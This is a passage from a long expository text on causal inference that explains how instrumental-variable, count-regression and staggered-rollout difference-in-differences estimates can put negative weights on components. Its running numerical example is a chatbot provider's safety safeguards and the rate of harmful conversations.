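The target is Σ β_j d_j and the estimand is Σ β_j s_j, so their difference is Σ β_j (d_j − s_j). Substituting β_j = τα_j + r_j leaves Σ r_j (d_j − s_j), because Σ α_j d_j and Σ α_j s_j both equal 1 and the τ terms cancel.

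With two components that each count one point per step, the formula becomes

target − estimand = (β₁ − β₂)(d₁ − s₁).

So the error is the difference between the two effects, multiplied by the difference between the planned and the actual change in strictness per point. For a provider that plans to raise both settings equally, this is (−4 + 1)(0.5 + 0.5) = −3, so the target of −2.5 is 3 below the estimate of +0.5. The error would be zero if strictness had an effect of only −1, or if the provider copied the release.

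An analyst can also use this version of the formula to bound the error. Suppose the analyst has good reason to think that the two effects differ by at most 1, and that the planned change in strictness per point differs from the release's by at most 0.5. The estimate is then off by at most 0.5. Without such limits, the error can be arbitrarily large.

In larger bundles, the plan needs to match the instrument only for the components whose effects per point differ from the rest. Suppose the provider also has break reminders, which the release left unchanged and which, like referral, lower harm by 1 per point. The estimate is then correct for any plan that lowers strictness by half a step per point, however the provider divides the 1.5-point increase between referrals and reminders.

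### A simulation in which every weight is positive

To show how large the error can be, Tsao and colleagues simulate a bundle of two components. The instrument raises both by one unit and each counts equally in the total, so each gets a weight of one half in the estimate. The second component's effect is fixed at 2, while the first component's effect, β₁, ranges from −1 to 4. The planned intervention has slopes of 2 and −1, so it adds each unit of the bundle by raising the first component by two and lowering the second by one. This gives

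target = 2β₁ − 2

estimand = (β₁ + 2) / 2 = β₁/2 + 1.

Positive numbers here mean that a component raises the outcome, so it helps to think of the outcome as something desirable.

| β₁ | Target | IV estimand |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +2 | +2 |
| 4 | +6 | +3 |

The estimate and the plan's effect are equal only at β₁ = 2, where the components are equally effective. At β₁ = 0.5 both components raise the outcome, so the estimate of +1.25 is correctly positive. But the plan gains 2 × 0.5 = 1 from the first component and loses 2 from the second, so its effect is −1. The signs differ because the plan raises the first component and lowers the second, whereas the instrument raised both. Tsao and colleagues simulate samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, and the larger samples bring the estimate closer to the estimand, not to the plan's effect.

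A second simulation fixes β₁ at 1 and changes only the plan. As d₁ goes from −2 to 2, the target falls from 4 to 0, while the estimand stays at 1.5. The data-generating process is the same throughout, so no analysis of the bundle data could show which of these effects the provider will get.

The same thing could happen with the safeguards. Suppose a release raises strictness and referral by one step each. The estimate is −2.5 per point, a sensible average of the effects of two helpful measures. The provider therefore decides to add another point. It also wants fewer complaints about blocked messages, so it raises referral by two steps and lowers strictness by one. The score rises by one point as planned, but harm increases by 2.

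A negative weight in the estimate is therefore a separate problem from a negative slope in the plan. The guarantee for measures that go up together also applies to the plan. If every measure helps and the plan lowers none of them, the target has the right sign.

### Why the data look like a broken exclusion restriction

The exclusion restriction fails for the safeguard score. Harris notes that it also fails for a treatment with hidden versions, unless the instrument only ever induces one of them. Proposition 2 in Tsao and colleagues shows exactly how this failure appears in data from linear models with normally distributed noise of equal variance.

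The proposition compares two models. In one, the instrument changes several components, which affect the outcome separately. In the other, there is a single treatment with a single effect β′, and the instrument also affects the outcome directly, by an amount δ′. This second model breaks the exclusion restriction in the ordinary way. For any bundle, the two models produce exactly the same joint distribution of the instrument, the confounder, the treatment and the outcome if

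β′ = Σ α_j β_j / Σ α_j²

δ′ = Σ β_j δ_j − β′ Σ α_j δ_j.

In the running example, the release did nothing except change the two settings. But with data on only the total score, an analyst couldn't rule out a false account in which the release also adds harm directly, even if the confounder were visible. In that account, β′ is (−4 − 1) / 2 = −2.5, so each point of safeguards prevents 2.5 harmful conversations per 10,000, and δ′ is 1 − (−2.5 × 2) = 6, so the release itself adds 6. The two extra points of safeguards remove 5 of these, leaving the net increase of 1.

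Economists' methods for correcting estimates when an instrument has a direct effect would, even if they worked perfectly, recover β′ = −2.5, the effect of raising both settings equally. That would be the wrong estimate for a provider that plans to add only referrals, whose target is −1. Tsao and colleagues stress that the right correction depends on the plan, which cannot be learned from the data.

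The direct effect can also be zero when the estimate differs from the effect of the planned intervention. With two equally scored components, the condition for δ′ = 0 reduces to (β₁ − β₂)(δ₁ − δ₂) = 0. This holds if the components are equally effective or if the instrument changes both by the same amount, as it did in the simulation. At β₁ = 0.5, the simulated data look exactly like data from a valid instrument and a single treatment with an effect of 1.25, but the planned intervention has an effect of −1. Comparing the estimates from several instruments (the Sargan test) can sometimes reveal that the components differ in effectiveness, but agreement between the estimates does not prove that the components are equally effective.

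Researchers often defend the exclusion restriction at length, usually by arguing that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Tsao and colleagues want them also to explain why the treatment is not a bundle, or else to defend proportional aggregation or a specific plan. This seems reasonable for safety measures, because the provider's announcement often lists the components.

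### Are the favourable conditions contrived?

Tsao and colleagues call instrument-tuned interventions "highly contrived". In their view, matching the instrument's proportions would take an extraordinary coincidence or detailed knowledge of how the instrument changed each component. This objection is strong when someone uses an estimate from one event to judge a different policy. *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation* argues more broadly that the choice of instrument defines the effect being estimated, and warns that an instrumental-variable estimate can be further from the effect of a given policy than an ordinary regression is. For example, if a confounded comparison of accounts gave −1.5 per point, it would be closer to the effect of adding referrals (−1) than the instrumental-variable estimate of +0.5 is.

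But sometimes the policy under consideration is the instrument itself. Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky (2018), in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*, note that the usual local effect is then of interest in its own right. A provider that tests a release on even-numbered accounts will often want to know whether to extend it to the odd-numbered ones. Doing so changes the settings in the same proportions, without any coincidence or special knowledge, because the provider ships the same software.

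If the provider gives the same release to all the remaining accounts, the reduced form is enough to predict the effect. Harm rose by 1 in the accounts that got the release, so it should rise by about 1 in the others. The ratio is useful when the score changes by a different amount. If the provider extends the release to only some of the remaining accounts and the average score rises by 0.8, harm should rise by about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

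Evidence from the courts shows how much a treatment's effect depends on repeating the same change. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, use data on New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The treatment is release, not a bundle, but judges can reach the same total release rate by freeing different defendants, much as the same safeguard score can result from changing different settings. Judges are assigned almost at random, so the judge can serve as an instrument. The paper compares two ways of raising every judge's release rate to that of the most lenient tenth.

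One way is to give all cases to those lenient judges. The data already include cases they decided, so the answer is precise. Among Black defendants, the share who miss court or are arrested again before trial would rise by 5.6 percentage points (with a confidence interval of 5.2 to 6.1). This calculation doesn't need the exclusion restriction. The other way is a quota that makes the stricter judges release as many people as the lenient ones do. Without further assumptions, the increase could then be anything from 0 to 10.5 points. The range is wide because the stricter judges might meet the quota by releasing people whom no judge releases now, and there are no data on how those people would behave. If the stricter judges would detain at most 2.5% of the people whom the lenient ones release, the range narrows to between 4.7 and 6.1 points.

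So "contrived" is too strong a word when a provider repeats its own rollout, though even a repeat may match the original only roughly, because software often sets a level instead of changing it by a fixed amount. Suppose the release sets strictness to 4 and referral to 6. Accounts that started at 5 and 3 lose one step of strictness and gain three of referral, as in the running example. Accounts in another country might start at 2 and 5, so the same software raises strictness by two steps and referral by one. Their score rises by 3, and the old estimate would have predicted that harm rises by 1.5, but harm falls by 9.

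A regulator is usually closer to the quota case. If it requires a higher safeguard score and lets each provider decide how to raise its score, the providers choose the slopes, and they have reasons to prefer whichever measure costs them least or annoys the fewest users. In the running example, a provider could gain one required point by adding two steps of referral and relaxing its filter by one, which would raise harm by 2. If the rule also forbade lowering any setting, the extra point would reduce harm by between 1 and 4, however the provider added it.

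## Safeguards that are on or off, and users who respond differently

So far, the safeguards in the running example have been settings that the provider adjusts by degrees for each account. Many real safeguards are modes that are either on or off, and users often choose the mode themselves. Negative weights can then arise even if the provider never weakens a safeguard, because a user who enters one protected mode may have to leave another.

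Harris's theory covers this case. The analyst records whether each person has a treatment, such as college attendance, but can't see which of several versions they have. The theory assumes that nobody has two versions at once. *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* points out that measures people can combine become mutually exclusive if each combination counts as its own version. For example, a filter and a referral message that can each be on or off give three protected versions (filter alone, referral alone, both) and one unprotected state.

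### An invitation that moves users between modes

Suppose the provider replaces its dials with two optional modes, and each account can use at most one. Compared with no mode, filter mode lowers harm by 4 and referral mode lowers it by 1. The provider invites even-numbered accounts to try referral mode. The analyst sees only whether an account is using a mode, not which one.

| Accounts | Share | Not invited | Invited | Change in harm |
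|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 10% | No mode | Referral mode | −1 |
| Switchers | 10% | Filter mode | Referral mode | +3 |
| Everyone else | 80% | Any | The same | 0 |
| All accounts | 100% | | | +0.2 |

Only the newcomers change from unprotected to protected, so the share of protected accounts rises by 10 percentage points. The estimate is 0.2 / 0.10 = +2, which makes protection look harmful.

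In Harris's formula, the weight on a version is the change in the share of people who have it, divided by the change in the share who have any version. Referral mode's share rises by 20 points and filter mode's falls by 10, so the share with any version rises by 10 and the weights are 2 and −1. The estimate is therefore 2 × (−1) − 1 × (−4) = +2.

Harris's scholarship example has the same weights. In it, the better version of college pays exactly double, so the estimate is zero. The estimate for the safeguards would also be zero if filter mode lowered harm by 2 instead of 4. With an effect of 4, the estimate is zero when there is one switcher for every three newcomers, and a higher ratio of switchers to newcomers gives it the wrong sign.

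An invitation to the stronger mode causes the opposite error. If 10% of accounts switch from no mode to filter mode and another 10% switch from referral mode to filter mode, harm falls by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The estimate is −7, although neither mode lowers harm by more than 4. Harris describes this risk for a scholarship that pays only for science and engineering degrees. If those degrees have higher returns, the estimate may overstate the return to any kind of college.

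Such switching matters in education research. Mountjoy (2021), in *Community Colleges and Upward Mobility*, studies American two-year colleges, which enrol nearly half of all first-time undergraduates. Easier access to them draws in some people who would not otherwise have gone to college and diverts others from four-year colleges. Mountjoy estimates the two effects separately because they work in opposite directions, and the net effect of access would hide both.

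### Defier treatments and defier individuals

Nobody in the table gives up protection because of the invitation, so monotonicity holds for the recorded treatment and there are no defiers. The switchers look like always-takers, since they are protected with or without the invitation. The standard theory assumes that an instrument does not affect the outcomes of always-takers, but here the switchers account for all of the added harm.

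Harris therefore distinguishes defier treatments from defier individuals. A defier individual leaves the treatment because of the instrument. A defier treatment is a version of the treatment that fewer people receive on balance because of the instrument, even though more people receive the treatment as a whole. Either can produce a negative weight, and either can occur without the other.

Słoczyński and colleagues give an example in which a recorded characteristic divides people into two groups. The instrument moves people into treatment in one group and moves people out of it, as defiers, in the other. The average treatment effect is positive in both groups and is 2 across everyone the instrument moves, but the estimate is −2. They also consider an estimand whose weights depend on the square of each group's first stage, so no weight can be negative.

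Squaring would not help with the two modes, because the invitation could raise the share of protected accounts by the same 10 points in every group in the data, including teenagers and adults, leaving no negative first stage to correct. An analyst may be right that the invitation would never change an account's label from protected to unprotected and still get an estimate with the wrong sign.

### Conditions that rule out negative weights

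If each version has the same effect on everyone, the weights depend only on how the instrument changes the total share of people in each version. Harris shows that the weights are then all zero or positive as long as the instrument doesn't reduce any version's share. Some users may leave filter mode, provided that at least as many others enter it.

If effects differ between people, it is not enough for equal numbers to leave and enter a version, because those who leave might have benefited more. Harris then requires that the instrument never move anyone out of any version (or, if it lowers take-up, never into one). This strengthens a condition from the economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto called unordered monotonicity. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) gives the intuition for their condition, which is that a change in the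 instrument makes some set of treatments more attractive than the rest, by an equal amount for every treatment in the set. The invitation to referral mode can meet that condition, with referral mode as the only member of the set, but it fails Harris's stronger one because the switchers leave filter mode.

In Harris's model of how people choose, the stronger condition holds in only two narrow cases. In one, the instrument makes every version more attractive by the same amount, so nobody's ranking of the versions changes. In the other, nobody in the comparison group has any version, so nobody can switch away from one. Harris finds it hard to imagine an instrument that meets the condition exactly, apart from assignment in a randomized trial where everyone complies.

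The second case may be more common with software than with colleges. If a provider gives only even-numbered accounts access to its first protected modes, no odd-numbered account can be in one, so every weight is zero or positive. This is no longer guaranteed at the next release, when the comparison accounts already have modes that the new one can replace.

Harris also gives a weaker condition, under which some people may leave a version if the instrument brings in enough others with the same average effect. For example, suppose 3% of accounts leave filter mode and 5% enter it. If a group of entrants equal to 3% of accounts has the same average effect as the leavers, the two groups cancel out. The estimate then reflects the remaining 2% and has no negative weight on filter mode. In the table above, nobody enters filter mode, so no entrants can offset the switchers.

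### Hidden versions of college

Harris applies the theory to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has followed 12,686 Americans since they were 14 to 22. The analysis uses 1,747 white men. The treatment is having attended college by age 25, and the outcomes are wages at each age from 26 to 50. The three instruments are average earnings in the man's county when he was 17, whether the county had a college when he was 14, and local tuition when he was 17.

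Harris argues that local earnings are less likely than a nearby college or lower tuition to move students between kinds of college. Good wages for school-leavers make every college less attractive relative to a job, but don't change how colleges compare with each other. A nearby college may draw students away from a better one further off. Lower tuition leaves students with more money, and some may respond by choosing an easier course or studying less.

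The method relies on the fact that an instrument's weights on the versions are the same for every outcome. Harris first estimates the return to college at each age with each instrument separately. The estimates from local earnings define one component and those from nearby college define another. The tuition estimates should then be the same mixture of the two at every age:

tuition estimate = θ × (local-earnings estimate) + (1 − θ) × (nearby-college estimate)

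Suppose the estimates at one age were 20% from local earnings, 10% from nearby college and −15% from tuition. Solving for θ gives −2.5, so the tuition estimate has a weight of −2.5 on the first component and 3.5 on the second. If the first two estimates at another age were 25% and 10%, the same weights would give a tuition estimate of −27.5%. Harris fits all 25 ages together, and any two-component explanation has to match the pattern across all of them.

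The estimated return for the local-earnings component ranges from 7.6% per year of college at age 26 to 30.1% at age 36. Most of these estimates are well above the roughly 10% common in earlier studies. Harris suggests that those studies may have understated the return because their instruments put negative weight on the better kinds of college.

However, the evidence for negative weights is weak. The estimated weight of tuition on the local-earnings component is −2.5, as in the illustration, but its standard error is 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.1 to 2.1, so the weight could easily be zero or positive. A statistical test rejects neither the two-component model (p = 0.904) nor a simpler model in which all three instruments measure a single effect (p = 0.339).

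Tuition is also a very weak instrument, with a first-stage F-statistic of 2.5, well below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Harris discounts this problem by citing Angrist and Kolesár's reassuring results. But those results are least reliable when an instrument moves people between versions while barely changing the total, and Harris suspects that tuition does this.

The survey data do not record which version of college each man attended, and the method assumes that a given version has the same effect on everyone. The instruments might therefore produce different estimates because they influence different men, even if college were the same everywhere. The range of 7.6% to 30.1% does not help determine whether the estimates differ because of the versions of college or because of the men, since it describes how one component's return varies with age.

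### Several instruments for one treatment

Mogstad, Torgovitsky and Walters (2021), in *The Causal Interpretation of Two-Stage Least Squares with Multiple Instrumental Variables*, use the same sample to explore the explanation that different instruments affect different men's college decisions. They estimate a return per year of college of 19.8% with local earnings as the instrument, −2.4% with nearby college, and 13.7% with both. The −2.4% estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it is not evidence that college lowers wages.

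Combining instruments in this way is common. Mogstad and colleagues surveyed 122 applied papers in five leading economics journals and found that 52 used more instruments than treatments in a single estimate. Researchers usually justify this by saying that monotonicity ensures positive weights, but Mogstad and colleagues show that with several instruments, monotonicity requires people to make choices in nearly the same way.

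Suppose a provider promotes one protected mode by email and by a prompt inside the app. Ana joins only if she gets the email, and Ben joins only if he sees the prompt. Neither message drives anyone away. But replacing the email with the prompt makes Ben join and Ana leave, which violates monotonicity because the condition covers that comparison too. Monotonicity would require everyone to find the same message more persuasive. If the messages could vary continuously in strength, the increase in one needed to offset a small decrease in the other would also have to be the same for all users on the verge of joining.

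Mogstad and colleagues propose a weaker condition, partial monotonicity, which requires each instrument to move everyone in the same direction while the others stay fixed. Ana and Ben satisfy it. Negative weights are possible under this condition, but an analyst can check for them. With two yes-or-no instruments that each encourage treatment, only the smaller of the two groups that respond to just one instrument can get a negative weight. If email-only users are the smaller group, their weight is negative exactly when accounts that got the email join less often, overall, than accounts that didn't. This can happen only if the two messages tend to go to different people.

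The extreme case is a test in which every user gets one of the two messages. Suppose 10% of users join only after a prompt and 6% join only after an email. Replacing the email with the prompt raises membership by 4 percentage points, so the weights are 2.5 on the first group and −1.5 on the second. If the mode lowers harm by 2 in the first group and by 4 in the second, the estimate is 2.5 × (−2) − 1.5 × (−4) = +1. Adding a third group that gets neither message would solve the problem, because the analyst could compare each message with no message.

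In the college data, the two instruments are positively correlated, and Mogstad and colleagues reject the hypothesis that any group of men has a negative weight (p = 0.001). They also find evidence against the stricter form of monotonicity (p = 0.046). These results do not contradict Harris, whose possible negative weight is on tuition, an instrument Mogstad and colleagues don't use. Their check also treats college as a single treatment, so it can't rule out a negative weight on a particular kind of college.

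*Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) handles defiers by contrasting two instruments with opposite patterns of compliance. The resulting average has no negative weights, and the analyst does not need to know who the defiers are.

### Versions grouped into clusters

In many studies, the data record the versions but the analyst merges them, for example by grouping university subjects into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and everything else. *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* derives what an estimate for such clusters measures when the instrument is an offer of a place. Students whose subject depends on the offer fall into four response types.

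| Subject after a STEM offer | Subject after a non-STEM offer | What the student adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | Non-STEM | The effect of STEM, with a positive weight |
| Non-STEM | STEM | The effect of STEM, with a negative weight |
| One STEM subject | Another STEM subject | The difference between two STEM subjects |
| One non-STEM subject | Another non-STEM subject | The difference between two non-STEM subjects |

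The students in the last two rows, like the switchers between filter and referral mode, change the reduced form but not the first stage, because they stay in the same cluster. The newcomers contribute −1 to the estimate and the switchers contribute +3, the difference between the modes, for a total of +2. This is the earlier calculation with the terms grouped differently.

Researchers who work with clusters usually assume cluster monotonicity, meaning that a STEM offer never makes anyone less likely to study a STEM subject. This rules out the second row but neither of the last two. A cluster-level exclusion restriction rules out those two as well, but only because it requires all subjects in a cluster to have the same effect on the outcome.

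The paper replaces these assumptions with two about individual subjects. First, a STEM offer must not make a student less likely to take any particular STEM subject. Second, a student who would end up outside STEM with either offer must take the same subject in both cases. With a valid instrument, these assumptions leave only the first row, so the estimate is an average with no negative weights. They still allow a student with an offer in physics to end up in engineering, as long as that student would have taken a non-STEM subject with a non-STEM offer. With more than two clusters, a further assumption must rule out moves to a third cluster.

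The application uses 49,272 applicants to Portuguese public universities who started between 2013 and 2016. Applicants rank up to six courses, and each course has a minimum score that nobody knows in advance. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff is therefore a natural experiment. The outcome is the number of study credits earned in the second year, when a full load is 60.

Studying STEM lowered the total by 3.15 credits, or about 88 hours of intended work, among students who preferred a STEM subject. Studying a non-STEM subject raised the total by 1.33 credits among students who preferred one. Each figure is an average of 12,544 possible effects, one for every combination of subjects offered and taken across the two clusters.

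Because the data include individual subjects, the paper can test some consequences of its assumptions, such as that a STEM offer should not reduce enrolment in any STEM subject. The tests find no violation when subjects are divided into STEM and non-STEM. When subjects are divided into eight broad fields, the tests reject the assumptions in samples where the student's second choice was health or personal services. One of these rejections concerns students choosing between personal services and humanities, both non-STEM in the coarser division. Passing the tests does not prove the assumptions, because a few students moving the wrong way can go unnoticed among many moving the right way.

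The STEM result is probably trustworthy, mainly because students rarely responded to offers in unexpected ways. An offer from the preferred subject raised enrolment in it by 87 percentage points on average, while enrolment in subjects other than the first and second choices changed by about 1 point. An invitation to use a chatbot's safety mode is unlikely to affect users' choices as strongly. The 1.33-credit figure is also an average of very different effects. About 30% of the weight is on the comparison of health with life sciences, where the estimated effect is close to zero, and another 10% is on the comparison of arts with architecture, where it is about 5 credits.

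### Users who leave

An applicant who misses a cutoff can't easily get around it, but a chatbot user can turn off a mode, open another account or switch to another company's chatbot. The effect of such users on an estimate is inferred here from theory, not measured.

Suppose the provider turns on referral mode by default for even-numbered accounts that have no protection. It also adds referral messages to filter mode on even-numbered accounts, which annoys some users into turning off protection altogether. If 12% of accounts gain referral mode and 3% leave filter mode, the share of protected accounts rises by 9 percentage points. Total harm falls by 0.12 in the first group and rises by 0.12 in the second, so the estimate is zero, assuming the messages have no effect on harm among users who keep filter mode. The users who left are defier individuals, and filter mode is a defier treatment.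 Some users might instead keep the protected account but have their risky conversations on a second, unrestricted one, and they would still be recorded as protected.

Users who move to another provider can push the error in the other direction. Suppose 5% of users have 100 harmful conversations per 10,000 and the rest have 10, so the average is 14.5 if everyone chats equally often. A new restriction drives away the first group and has no other effect. The provider's average falls to 10, so the restriction appears to work, but the same conversations now take place elsewhere. This error comes from missing data on the people who left, so even an estimate with only positive weights would be wrong.

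How much the users who leave filter mode bias the estimate depends on why they leave. If they leave because the filter keeps blocking their dangerous requests, it was preventing more harm for them than for the average user, and new users of the mode are unlikely to cancel them out as Harris's weaker condition requires. If they leave because it blocks harmless questions about medicine or fiction, it was preventing little harm for them, and a negative weight on its effect would hardly change the estimate. The provider could investigate this by comparing the requests the filter blocked for users who left with those it blocked for users who stayed.

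## Negative weights without an instrument: counting safeguards and staggered rollouts

Analysts who have no instrument often use one of two simpler methods. They may regress harm on the number of safeguards on each account or, if a provider introduced a measure in different regions at different dates, compare how harm changed in each region. Both methods can make useful safeguards look harmful because of which accounts or regions they compare, whereas with an instrument the problem came from how the instrument changed each component.

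### Counting safeguards

Suppose a provider has three safeguards that are each either on or off. A filter lowers the number of harmful conversations per 10,000 by 4, a referral message by 1 and break reminders by 1, and the effects add up. An account with only the filter therefore has 4 fewer harmful conversations per 10,000 than an unprotected account, while an account with only the referral message and reminders has 2 fewer. The second account has one more safeguard than the first, but also 2 more harmful conversations per 10,000.

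Caetano and colleagues call this an incongruent comparison. One account has a single safeguard and the other has two different ones, so going from the first to the second means dropping one safeguard and adding two. In a congruent comparison, one safeguard is added and the rest stay the same. Going from the filter alone to the filter plus the referral message is congruent, and it lowers harm by 1.

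An incongruent comparison combines a swap with an addition, as did the earlier release that lowered strictness and raised referral. Here, replacing the filter with the referral message raises harm by 3 and adding reminders lowers it by 1, so harm rises by 2 overall.

Caetano and colleagues show that the same total can also be written using congruent comparisons alone, but then one of them has a minus sign:

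(add reminders to referral) + (add referral to the filter) − (add the filter to referral) = −1 − 1 − (−4) = +2

The filter's benefit counts against safeguards, so a better filter would make the estimate look worse.

### Why random assignment does not help

Suppose the provider assigns safeguards to accounts at random, with the odds in the table. Users with different sets of safeguards are then alike on average, so there is no confounding.

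| Number of safeguards | Which ones | Share of accounts with that number | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Filter | 80% | −4 |
| One | Referral | 10% | −1 |
| One | Reminders | 10% | −1 |
| Two | Filter and referral | 10% | −5 |
| Two | Filter and reminders | 10% | −5 |
| Two | Referral and reminders | 80% | −2 |

On average, one safeguard lowers harm by 3.4 and two lower it by 2.6. If every account has one or two, a regression of harm on the count gives +0.8, even though all three safeguards reduce harm. Randomization makes the users comparable, but accounts with one safeguard still have different kinds of safeguards from accounts with two.

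If all the sets were equally common, the averages would be −2 and −4, and the regression would give −2, which is the average effect of the three safeguards. The six congruent comparisons average −2, but so do the three incongruent ones (+2, −4 and −4), so the weights behind a comparison of counts are not unique, unlike those of the instrumental-variable estimate. Caetano and colleagues look for the set of weights that relies least on incongruent comparisons. In the table, 80% of the accounts with one safeguard have the filter, but only 20% of those with two do, so at least 60% of the weight must fall on comparisons in which the filter disappears.

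Analysts can check whether the average amount of any component falls as the total rises. If it does, some incongruent comparisons are unavoidable. They may also be unavoidable when no average falls.

Adding accounts with no safeguards or with all three would improve the estimate. No safeguard can be dropped in going from none to one or from two to three, so those steps are always congruent. With equal numbers of accounts at each count from zero to three, the regression coefficient in this example would be −1.72, which has the right sign and is close to −2.

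The problem can arise in more ways as the number of safeguards grows. With three on/off safeguards, 3 of the 15 possible pairs of sets whose counts differ by one are incongruent. The proportion is 24 of 56 with four safeguards, 130 of 210 with five, and 600 of 792 with six. It grows even faster when safeguards have several levels. These figures count what is possible, and a provider that always adds safeguards in the same order will produce no incongruent pairs.

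Comparing providers is riskier, even if none of them ever drops a safeguard. Suppose one company has only a filter and plans to add referrals, while another started with reminders and has already added referrals. An analyst who ranks companies by their number of safeguards will make the same incongruent comparison, between the filter alone and reminders plus referrals.

### Children's activities

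Caetano and colleagues examine how much this matters in real data, using time diaries from 214 American children of low socio-economic status in 2019. The treatment is weekly hours of "enrichment", the total time spent on lessons, organised sports, volunteering, and before- and after-school programmes, rounded to half-hours. The outcome is an index of social, emotional and behavioural skills, measured in standard deviations.

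The warning sign appears by 1.5 hours of enrichment, where children spend less time on lessons, on average, than children with one hour. Even with the most favourable weights, incongruent comparisons make up 38% of the step from 1 to 1.5 hours, 34% of the next step and 40% of the one after that. The last step, from 2.5 to 3 hours, has no congruent comparisons.

Averaged over all the steps, an increase in the total is associated with a change of −0.040 in the skill index. With congruent comparisons alone, the average is −0.087, about twice as large. The sign changes at the step from 2 to 2.5 hours, where children with 2.5 hours score 0.103 higher but the congruent comparisons give −0.237.

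These numbers are weak evidence about enrichment. The standard errors on the two averages are 0.035 and 0.063, so neither differs clearly from zero, and the analysis doesn't adjust for differences between families. Caetano and colleagues present the example only as an illustration. They argue that the gap between the averages still matters because both come from the same children and differ only in the comparisons they include. Their argument is mostly sound, though the congruent average must also omit the step to 3 hours. The data still show that incongruent comparisons can dominate with only four components and fairly low totals.

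Caetano and colleagues also suggest comparing each total with zero, a remedy that needs no data on the components. An untreated child has no activities to drop, so every such comparison is congruent. The average difference between children with some enrichment and children with none is −0.167 (standard error 0.068). In the safeguard example, comparing accounts that have two safeguards with unprotected accounts gives −2.6, the correct average effect of the pairs in use. But this comparison does not estimate the effect of adding another safeguard, and it requires unprotected accounts, which a provider may not have.

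### Staggered rollouts

In a staggered rollout, a provider introduces a measure to different groups on different dates. Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* that firms often launch features this way because of practical constraints, and that analysts then treat the launch as a natural experiment.

The usual method is difference-in-differences. The analyst takes the change in harm in a region that got the measure and subtracts the change over the same period in a region that did not. This gives the effect of the measure if harm would have followed the same trend in both regions without it, which is called the common trends assumption. With many regions and dates, analysts usually run a two-way fixed effects regression, which regresses harm on an indicator for whether the measure is in force, plus an indicator for each region and each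 month. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) reports that 20% of the empirical articles published in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used this method.

They also give a small example in which the regression has the wrong sign, adapted here with the signs reversed to describe harm. Region 2 gets a referral message starting in month 2, and region 1 gets it starting in month 3. Without the message, harm would be 20 in both regions every month. The message lowers harm by 1 in its first month and by 4 in its second, perhaps because users take time to trust the helpline.

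| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Region 2 | 20 | 19 | 16 |

The regression coefficient is the average of two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, harm falls by 1 in region 2 and does not change in region 1, which gives the correct effect of −1. From month 2 to month 3, harm falls by 1 in region 1, which has just received the message, and by 3 in region 2, which serves as the control. This gives −1 − (−3) = +2. The average is +0.5, so the message appears to increase harm.

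The second comparison goes wrong because region 2 already has the message. Harm in region 2 is falling because the message is becoming more effective, but the calculation treats that fall as the trend region 1 would have followed without the message, so region 1 seems to have done worse than expected.

### Which regions and months get negative weights

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that under common trends the coefficient is a weighted sum of the effects in each region and month with the measure. When all regions are the same size, the weight is proportional to

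1 − (share of months in which the region has the measure) − (share of regions that have it that month) + (share of all region-months that have it).

In the example, this gives:

- Region 1, month 3: 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6
- Region 2, month 2: 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3
- Region 2, month 3: 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6

Dividing each by their total, 1/3, gives weights of 1/2, 1 and −1/2. The estimate is therefore

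1/2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) − 1/2 × (−4) = +0.5.

If the effect had been −1 throughout, the estimate would have been −1, since the weights add up to one.

The formula implies that in a staggered rollout, negative weights tend to fall on regions that adopted the measure early, in the later months of the data, when most other regions have it too. If the measure becomes more effective with time, its largest benefits are the most likely to get negative weights and so lower the estimate.

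The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon proved a general version of the breakdown into two comparisons. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) explains that later adopters serve as controls for early adopters before getting the treatment themselves, and that early adopters, which already have the treatment, then serve as controls for later ones. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out that the breakdown is arithmetic and holds whether or not the regions share a common trend.

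Effects that change over time are an obvious risk with bundles. In the example, the −1 and −4 could describe a "safety programme" that began as a referral message and gained a filter a month later. An analyst who records the programme only as on or off would see its effect grow as the provider adds to it.

Negative weights are common in practice. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) examines countries that abolished primary school fees at different dates and finds negative weights on about 26% of the country-years without fees. In data from a 2011 study by Gentzkow and colleagues, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille find that 40% of the weights are negative. A wrong sign is rarer, because the effects must also differ enough from one another. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille calculate the smallest standard deviation of the effects at which all of them could be zero or have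 the opposite sign to the estimate. For the estimate of +0.5 above, a standard deviation of 0.47 is enough, because effects of 0, 0 and −1 would also produce it. An effect could easily vary that much as users get used to a message, so the +0.5 is weak evidence that the message is harmful.

Planning the rollout in advance may not prevent the problem. Xiong and colleagues derive the schedule that gives the most precise estimate if the effect is constant. With six regions and three months, one region would get the measure in month 1, two more in month 2, and another two in month 3. By the formula above, the first region's effect in month 3 has a negative weight (1 − 1 − 5/6 + 1/2 = −1/3). Xiong and colleagues suggest that variation in the effect can be treated as part of the random error. This is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to timing, but not if the effect grows month by month.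 They also design a separate schedule for treatments whose effects carry over into later periods.

Analysts who record a safeguard score instead of an on/off measure face the same problem. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) extends the results to treatments that vary in amount. For these treatments, the regression also compares regions that adopted at the same time but at different levels, using the lower-level regions as controls.

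### Several measures with different dates

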